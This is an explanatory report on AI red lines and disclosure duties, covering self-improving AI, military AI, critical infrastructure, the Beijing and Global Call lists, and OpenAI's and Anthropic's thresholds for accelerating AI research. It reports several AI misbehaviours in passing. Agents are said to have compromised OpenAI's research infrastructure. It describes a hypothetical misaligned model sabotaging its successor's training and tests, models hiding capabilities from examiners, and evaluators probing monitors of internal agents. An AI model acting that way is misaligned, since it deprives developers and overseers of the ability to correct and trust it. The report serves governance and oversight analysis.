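# Early red lines and transparency rules for self-improving AI, military AI and AI in critical infrastructure

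## What red lines and disclosure duties are, and the three areas at issue

Governments, companies and international bodies use red lines and disclosure duties, among other tools, to control how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. A disclosure duty, or transparency requirement, obliges a company or public body to give specified facts about an AI system or its use to the public, a regulator or an independent evaluator. Proposals for both often concern three areas: AI that helps build better AI, or recursive self-improvement (RSI); AI in warfare; and AI that controls critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water and transport whose failure would endanger many people.

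### Red lines and ordinary risk management

In most safety regulation, engineers estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, then add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The model for this came from nuclear power. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study in 1975 that broke a reactor accident into smaller events, put a probability on each and combined the probabilities into one estimate. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) takes a similar approach to everyday AI projects: the team identifies the risks, chooses how to treat them and justifies the choice.

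A red line bans an action outright, as with nerve-gas attacks, for which nobody calculates an acceptable rate. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines.

One argument for treating some AI risks this way is that the usual risk calculation requires a list of possible failures, and nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. Another is that punishment comes too late when the harm is permanent. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an outside contribution to the OECD's policy site, argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control.

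*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says there will probably be no obvious moment when AI becomes dangerous, so a useful red line has to come well before the point of no return. It also notes that early lines can be wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worried about releasing its language model GPT-2, but banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

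Many limits called red lines are also less strict than the name suggests. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds that developers must not cross without effective mitigation. A developer with effective mitigation may still cross them, so the commitment falls about halfway between a strict prohibition and risk management.

### What a rule can limit

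A red line can restrict what people may use an AI system for. One example is the rule "No AI system may take the decision to launch a nuclear weapon", under which the same software might still lawfully sort radar images. The EU's AI Act already contains bans of this kind, including one on social scoring, as Tech Policy Press notes in *The AI Red Line Challenge*. Authorities usually enforce these bans like other rules on human conduct, by imposing penalties after a violation.

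The red line "No AI system may copy itself without authorisation" limits how a system behaves. It applies even when a user asks the system to copy itself, so the developer must build compliance into the system and demonstrate it before release. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group of experts including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, compares this requirement with the guarantees that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear energy. The OECD article acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably cannot meet this standard.

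A capability limit bars companies from developing a model above a stated threshold of skill, whether or not the model ever uses that skill. The CeSIA agenda quotes an example from OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company would halt further development of any model that could fully automate AI research until it had specified adequate safeguards. Such a limit can take effect before any harm occurs, but it also restricts good uses of the same skill and depends on tests that measure the skill correctly.

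A rule such as "No developer may let AI train its successor unsupervised" limits an activity. An inspector would look more at who approved the training run and who could stop it than at test scores, since a developer could break the rule with a weak model or follow it with a very strong one.

Existing rules focus mainly on how AI is used. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. They found that prohibitions on what someone does with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. As a result, they write, enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

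The other kinds of red line are harder to write because a testable line needs a clear definition. Self-copying involves identifiable actions, but "power-seeking" does not. For example, an AI system that requests more computing power to finish a harmless job might or might not count. The World Economic Forum paper acknowledges that even "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, since what counts as useful advice depends on what the user already knows.

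Precise red lines also have drawbacks. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who were divided on whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the danger that motivated it. Another described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

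### Three levels of disclosure

Publication lets anyone check a company's statements against each other over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little help) for every workday of human work. By November the figure was 5.7. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public information is more likely to produce accountability because journalists, academics and civil society groups can use it.

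But competitors also read what companies disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that disclosing a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own research, and that details of safeguards could help people or misbehaving models evade them. Companies therefore tend to publish summaries, and they choose which ones unless the law requires disclosure.

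Confidential reports to a regulator can include sensitive details such as how a company divides its computing power, which unreleased models are helping to train their successors, and how long agents run without human steering. California's law SB 53 already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A regulator that receives comparable reports from several companies can see patterns that no single company can, and may have the power to act on them. But the regulator still depends on what each company reports about itself, and the public cannot easily tell whether the regulator has acted on the reports.

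Independent evaluators with access to a company's systems can uncover facts that the company does not know. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors internal agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have reported beforehand because it did not know about them.

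In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose a more systematic test. Testers would plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the human reviewers at AI companies.

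Evaluators depend on the company for access, and often for permission to publish. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic the most extensive so far, but redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on the computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway.

### The three areas

In AI research, agents now write code, run experiments and check one another's work. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In August it "led" 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could distort the training of its successor or the tests that should expose the fault. Pistillo and colleagues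 call this a "misalignment cycle". The cycle is hypothetical, but human review is already limited. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. A developer that found such a fault late might have to discard several generations of models, having relied on those same models to check the work.

Armed forces use AI to sift images from satellites and drones, suggest targets and steer vehicles. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon could mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, and many weapons running the same software could repeat the mistake before a commander noticed. With nuclear weapons, the fear is that an AI system could turn a false alarm into a launch within minutes. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, and the other side may retaliate before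 anyone has explained the error. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), they remain widely divided over what to prohibit.

Operators of infrastructure can use AI to forecast electricity demand, run pumps and valves, or time traffic signals. The risk grows when the software controls equipment directly instead of advising operators. A wrong command can overload power lines and spread an outage across regions, or send badly treated water to households before laboratory tests detect the problem. Most such failures are local and repairable, so the case for an absolute limit rests on the rare ones that spread. Water pumps, telephones and hospitals all need electricity, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace.

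### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together. The process does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, but the gains from one round must increase the capacity to make the next.

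The weak sense is a compounding speed-up, in which people still direct the research and AI makes each round faster than the last. It is like a toolmaker who designs every lathe herself but uses each one to build the next, more precise one more quickly. In the strong sense, full RSI, an AI system designs and trains its successor without human work or decisions, and the cycle then repeats.

Public statements about RSI often don't specify which sense is meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026), while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet". The two statements are consistent because Amodei meant the speed-up and his colleagues meant full RSI. OpenAI's usage varies in the same way. Its June policy paper, *Democratic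 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), describes early signs of RSI in the sense of AI development "accelerated by AI", but in September the company wrote that it did not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. A law that banned "RSI" without defining it could therefore apply to the leading companies' everyday work, or only to something that does not yet exist.

Current practice fits the weak sense, though some experiments are near the border. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks there needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic describes a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every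 experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, shows how the remaining human share of the research limits its speed. If AI does a fraction p of the research s times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even infinitely fast AI gives at most a tenfold speed-up when 90% of the work is automated, and at most a hundredfold speed-up at 99%. Each task that people hand over therefore adds more speed than the one before, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand over the last ones. Under full RSI, human work no longer limits the pace, which depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

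The formula does not predict what will happen, because it takes the split of the work as given and leaves out whether new ideas get harder to find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. It adds that new data may not settle the question, because experts with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works.

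### Who observes, who decides and what follows

How well a limit on AI holds depends on what exactly it limits, who can observe that, who decides whether someone has broken it, and what happens if they have. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. By its own account, OpenAI noticed the problem, judged how serious it was and set the conditions for restarting. A binding rule would have to assign at least some of those jobs to someone else.

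Few institutions are ready to take them. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings. For RSI, there is no consensus on which warning signs should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* took this as its starting point. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a pause, adds that someone must also specify "what lifts it".

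## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Beijing statement

The two best-known lists of AI red lines come from scientists and campaigners, who have no power to enforce them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. In September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and gave ten examples.

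### The five Beijing lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. First, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. Second, none should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Third, none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. Fourth, none should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Fifth, none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

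The ban on deception helps keep tests for the other red lines reliable. If a model can hide a skill from its examiners, passing a test for self-copying or cyberattacks is only weak evidence that it lacks those skills.

The signatories wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. Governments would register models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. A country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met the common standard.

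Of the three areas, the list directly addresses only recursive self-improvement. It omits nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons and AI that runs power grids or waterworks.

### What "approval and assistance" requires

The signatories extended the first line beyond exact copies to new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The line therefore covers full RSI, in which the successor may be a separate model. Without the extension, a developer could argue that a model that trains a successor has not improved *itself*.

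The phrase "explicit human approval and assistance" sets two conditions, and the second is stricter. If a company's directors ordered an AI system to design and train its successor, and nobody then worked on the project until the new model was ready, the work would have human approval but no human assistance. Read literally, the Beijing line forbids this. It allows a compounding speed-up at any pace, provided that people approve the work and do some of it.

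The statement does not specify how much assistance counts as "some". An engineer who restarts a crashed training run or plugs in the computers has, in a sense, assisted. The statement also leaves open whether the approval must come from an engineer, a chief executive or a regulator, and whether one approval can cover a long series of successors. A company might comply by paying someone to press a button, which would hardly slow the process or help anyone understand it.

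The words "be able to" are also hard to interpret. A system would cross the line if it could improve itself, even if it never did. But that ability depends partly on the system's surroundings, since a model that knows how to train a successor still needs computing power and access to the training code. If security measures count, a developer can comply by restricting a very capable model's access to these resources. Otherwise, the developer must avoid building a model with the skill at all, and so give up a useful research assistant.

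### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were CeSIA, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations among the first signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The list later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

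Several signatories work at leading AI companies, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had backed an earlier statement on AI risk but did not endorse this one at its launch. The earlier statement asked the world to treat AI risk as a priority, whereas the Call asked for binding rules.

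The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes the dangers and urges governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but the signed text contains no specific ones. The campaign's website gives examples in its FAQ and notes that the campaign does not endorse any particular one.

Six of the examples restrict what people may do with AI. Two of these concern armed forces. One prohibits delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and the other bans the use of weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. The other four cover mass surveillance, AI that poses as a human, harm to children, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts.

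The remaining four examples limit AI systems themselves. One prohibits the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. It targets attackers and would not apply to a water company that let unreliable software run its own pumps. The closest limit on such a company is a ban on systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. Another example covers help with weapons of mass destruction.

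The last red line on the Global Call's list adapts the Beijing statement's line on self-improvement. It bans systems capable of copying or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", and cites the same consensus of Chinese and American scientists. But the organisers dropped the word "assistance" and the sentence about successors. This version therefore permits full RSI, which the Beijing line banned, as long as a human explicitly authorises it. Company directors could comply by signing an order and walking away.

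### Which areas merit an early limit

The organisers' case for red lines rests on four criteria: the harm is severe, nobody can undo it, governments already agree on part of the answer, and outsiders can verify compliance. The third criterion is practical, because rival governments are more likely to sign a rule whose principle they have already accepted.

Nuclear launch meets the first three criteria better than anything else on either list. A single mistaken launch could kill millions of people, nobody could reverse it, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to launch. Verification is the weak point because neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors study its command systems.

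There is less agreement on other autonomous weapons. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, China and France opposed weapons that operate without human control, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA and one of the Call's lead organisers. Yet the Geneva talks on such weapons produced only an extension to 2028. Compliance is also hard to check, because a software update can remove the human from a weapon's decisions without visibly changing the hardware.

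If the fears about recursive self-improvement (RSI) are right, the potential harm is about as severe and irreversible as any, because people who lose control of a system that can build its own successors may never regain it. But this is a forecast, whereas governments have seen what nuclear weapons do. Agreement so far comes mainly from scientists and companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for an international AI watchdog, and Anthropic cited internal evidence of RSI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

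The campaign held six workshops with officials, researchers and company staff, and reports that the same six areas of risk came up each time. Self-improvement was not a separate area, though it would fit under "loss of control". Because the campaign ran the workshops itself, the results are modest evidence of what governments would accept.

Verification is a serious problem for RSI too. The work takes place inside a company's own data centres and looks like ordinary training from outside. A regulator would learn from the register proposed in Beijing that a large training run was under way, but not how much of the work people had done.

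Critical infrastructure is almost the opposite case. Inspectors can visit a power station, find out which commands the software may issue without an operator, and try the manual override. But only the rare failures that spread are severe enough to justify an absolute ban. Cyberattacks could cause such failures, but verification is difficult again there because the skill of finding flaws in a grid's software is equally useful to the people who repair them.

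Nuclear launch ranks first on these criteria. Self-improvement ranks high on danger but low on agreement and verification, so a government that wants to limit it must decide whether to act before agreement or verification improves.

### Acting before the capability exists

According to Pillay in *The time for AI self-regulation is over*, the campaign wants technical tests and independent verification to prove in advance that AI systems will not cross the lines, rather than liability after the harm. Segerie worries that a few organisations with vast computing resources could cross a dangerous threshold before any law is in place.

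A ban is also politically easier to adopt early. A company that has not yet built a fully automated laboratory has only a plan to give up. Once it has built one, its investors and customers depend on the results, and its rivals may have built their own. The Beijing signatories similarly said that researchers should work out how to measure the red lines before there is a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

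The organisers support their case with earlier treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and ozone-depleting substances. These show that hostile governments can agree on strict limits. But in each case the technology already existed, and in most the damage was obvious. The closest precedent on their list for banning a technology before it exists is the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which is not binding.

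The main objection to early rules is that they lock in bad definitions. Legislators who have not yet seen a danger describe it in terms of current technology, and treaties take a long time to amend.

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, made a version of this objection to the Call. They saw no natural threshold on which countries would converge, and expected the vagueness to cause "confusion and conflict in the future". Segerie conceded part of this. His team could not agree on wordings, and he thought some drafts would have done more harm than good. He had almost concluded that any concrete line in the text would be a mistake.

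He replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. A safety limit for aircraft or nuclear plants might be a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Regulators could have set it ten times higher or lower, but having a limit matters more than its exact value. The comparison is weaker for self-improving AI. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its parts, but nobody has an accepted way to calculate the yearly chance of losing control of an AI system. A red line for self-improvement would have to use something more measurable, such as the speed of research or the share of it that people still do.

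Segerie also proposed keeping the technical definitions out of the treaty. Governments would agree on the prohibition, and an expert body would define it and update the definition as the science changed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. In 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals without renegotiating the treaty. But governments would be signing a ban whose scope others could later change. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the same Security Council debate, and would probably resist giving an international body that power.

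A misplaced registration threshold does less harm than a misplaced ban, because it creates some paperwork for companies rather than stopping useful research. The register would also give regulators facts they need to define a later ban well.

### The missing word

Some critics thought the Call had left out the most important red line, a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Neither the Call's text nor its examples mention superintelligence. The critics argued that this ban should come first because separate bans on weapons or self-copying might do little to restrain such a system. They also worried that leaving the word out would make the subject look less serious.

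Segerie answered that a red line should also catch the precursors of superintelligence, and that the self-improvement example was included for this reason. He pointed out that the signed text does warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". The organisers had also debated using the word "extinction", but decided not to put it at the centre because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They wrote instead about the loss of "meaningful human control", which early signatories found more concrete and which would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

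This account of coalition-building is persuasive, and the list of signatories supports it. The argument about precursors is weaker because it depends on a strict line against self-improvement. The Call's example would let a company pursue full recursive self-improvement with authorisation, and a compounding speed-up directed by people might also lead to superintelligence.

In the same discussion, Segerie offered tougher candidate red lines. One would ban deploying any system that a panel chosen by an international institution judged to have a non-trivial chance of killing everyone. Because the ban would apply at deployment, a company could still build such a system and might argue that using it internally did not count as deployment. Another, taken from a separate public letter, would ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

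### The deadline of December 2026

As of early December 2026, governments have not begun to negotiate a general treaty on AI red lines, so the Call's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

According to TVC News, governments and companies had earlier agreed that the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 would define risk thresholds. It did not, and Britain refused to sign the final declaration because it lacked practical clarity. The Call's organisers then set out a more modest plan than their headline demand. A UN resolution or a statement by willing governments, by the end of 2026, would only open the way to negotiations. They hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, would produce a set of clear lines for this purpose. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reported that representatives of 170 countries attended,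 but that one co-chair warned governments not to "stop the innovation" and the next session is in 2027.

In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, backed by 22 political leaders. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, but did not specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

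France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign either.

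The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to give qualified independent experts access and to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

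These commitments are voluntary and mostly concern disclosure. The Paris Call sets no common level of risk at which a developer must stop, so a company with a shutdown mechanism can decide for itself when to use it. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

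Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. This moves the target to November 2027 and makes the goal less demanding. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that the framework would include coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. Guterres separately pressed for a ban on autonomous weapons, the only prohibition he sought.

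Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that US President Donald Trump had gathered AI executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

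French President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call by the time of the Barbados summit. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he wanted companies to accept the Call's principles as a condition of market access. The Beijing scientists had proposed a similar condition for whole countries. Macron's condition could put pressure on Google and Meta, which have many customers in Europe, even without an American signature. But market regulators would first need limits precise enough to check whether companies comply.

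## OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set a numerical threshold for how fast AI research must become before they treat the speed-up as dangerous. OpenAI's main threshold is five times the pace of 2024. Anthropic's is twice the pace it would expect without help from AI, and the company announced in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold. Both thresholds are company policy, so each company wrote its own rule, interprets it and can change it.

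### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines a High level and a more serious Critical level.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. People still direct the research at this level. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard. A separate provision also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for models that can act for long periods without direction. OpenAI treats High mainly as a warning to prepare, because by the time a model reaches it, the company would need to have made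 significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical threshold requires.

OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under this version of the framework, fell short of High in all three areas. Its use of AI has grown a great deal since, and it reported 5.7 workdays of agent work per human workday for November 2026. That figure measures the amount of work, so it does not establish that the agents have the impact of one assistant each, which is how High is defined.

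A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is that the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and sustains this pace for several months.

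In principle, testers could detect the leading indicator before anyone put the model to work. The lagging indicator appears only after research has been running at high speed for months. People might still be directing research that moves five times as fast, so despite the phrase "fully automated", the Critical level covers a very rapid compounding speed-up as well as full RSI.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework. Specifying them should not be enough to end the halt, even though the halt rule read literally requires only that, because OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development.

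The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may consult outside experts. The company's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

### Whether a newer version is in force

The version of 15 April 2025 still appears to apply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, applied the 2025 definitions to a forthcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, but there has been no sign of a replacement since. Alongside the older framework, OpenAI uses a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law.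 This document lists self-improvement among the causes of losing control of a model but sets no figure for a speed-up in AI research.

The Astra case also gives some idea of what a halt would involve. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached Critical for cyberattacks, where the framework requires the same halt as for self-improvement. In practice, "halt further development" meant pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead. But OpenAI acted on a suspicion, without waiting for proof. If it did the same for self-improvement, it would have to act well before several months of fivefold speed had passed.

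### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, also sets a threshold that can be reached in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

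Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also twice as fast as the best rate it has seen sustained without them over at least three generations of models. The February 2026 version of the policy instead measured the doubling against the pace from 2018 to 2024.

Anthropic counts progress in its models' overall capabilities. When readers pointed out that the February wording might refer to researchers' productivity, Anthropic (2026) rejected that reading. The two measures can differ widely. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

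A doubling that comes from hiring more people or buying more computers does not count, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July Anthropic narrowed the test further, so that steady or slowing overall progress does not meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company reasoned that whatever is holding progress back might keep offsetting the help from AI. A company could therefore come to depend on AI for most of its progress without meeting the test. Anthropic admitted in the same update that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

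The word "expect" allows Anthropic to declare this threshold met based on a forecast, much earlier than OpenAI's lagging indicator would allow. Acting early matters because the process may be hard to stop once it is under way. Anthropic told investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the policy does not specify how confident the company must be or how far ahead it should look.

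### What follows from crossing Anthropic's threshold

Crossing the threshold does not force Anthropic to stop training. Earlier versions of the policy required the company to stop if it could not be certain that its AI would be safe, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

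The policy now has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another that it recommends to the whole industry. Under the first, Anthropic will log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for sabotage or suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will also test its models for hidden misalignment, partly by examining their internal workings, and fund unconventional research into defending them against the best-resourced attackers.

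Anthropic must also submit to outside review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and redactions would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and publish their findings. This disclosure duty is the firmest new obligation that the threshold creates.

The industry-wide list is far more demanding. Under it, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody has trained them, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic promises to delay development until it meets this standard only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk, it also promises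 to delay if necessary to match their precautions. Neither condition is likely to hold while several companies are within a few months of one another in AI development.

OpenAI thus combines a high threshold with a halt, and Anthropic a low threshold with duties that mostly concern monitoring and disclosure.

### How much progress each threshold allows

The amount of progress made before a threshold is crossed is the pace multiplied by the time. Six months at five times the old pace brings as much progress as 2.5 years at the old pace, and six months at twice the old pace brings as much as one year. The result depends heavily on the length of "several months", which OpenAI does not define.

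| Time at the faster pace | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at five times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2 years 6 months |
| 9 months | 1 year 6 months | 3 years 9 months |

OpenAI's example gives the same result. If a generation of models takes four weeks instead of 20, six months is enough for six and a half generations, which would have taken 130 weeks, or 2.5 years, at the old pace.

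AI progress multiplies from year to year. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together gives a ninefold increase. Two years' worth of such progress is an 81-fold increase. On the same assumptions, six months at double speed would bring a ninefold increase, and six months at five times the normal speed would bring a 243-fold increase.

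*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, gives a somewhat higher figure of about three years for the progress that OpenAI's lagging indicator allows. The post also assumes six months and an instant jump to five times the old pace, which gives 2.5 years, so "about three" is a generous rounding. Three full years of progress would take a little over seven months at the fivefold pace.

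Research would probably speed up gradually, and that assumption also gives three years. If the pace rose steadily over two months from the old level to five times that level, it would average three times the old pace, so those two months would add half a year of progress before the six months at full speed began. The critic expected research to keep accelerating, to 10 or 20 times the old pace, in which case three years would be too low.

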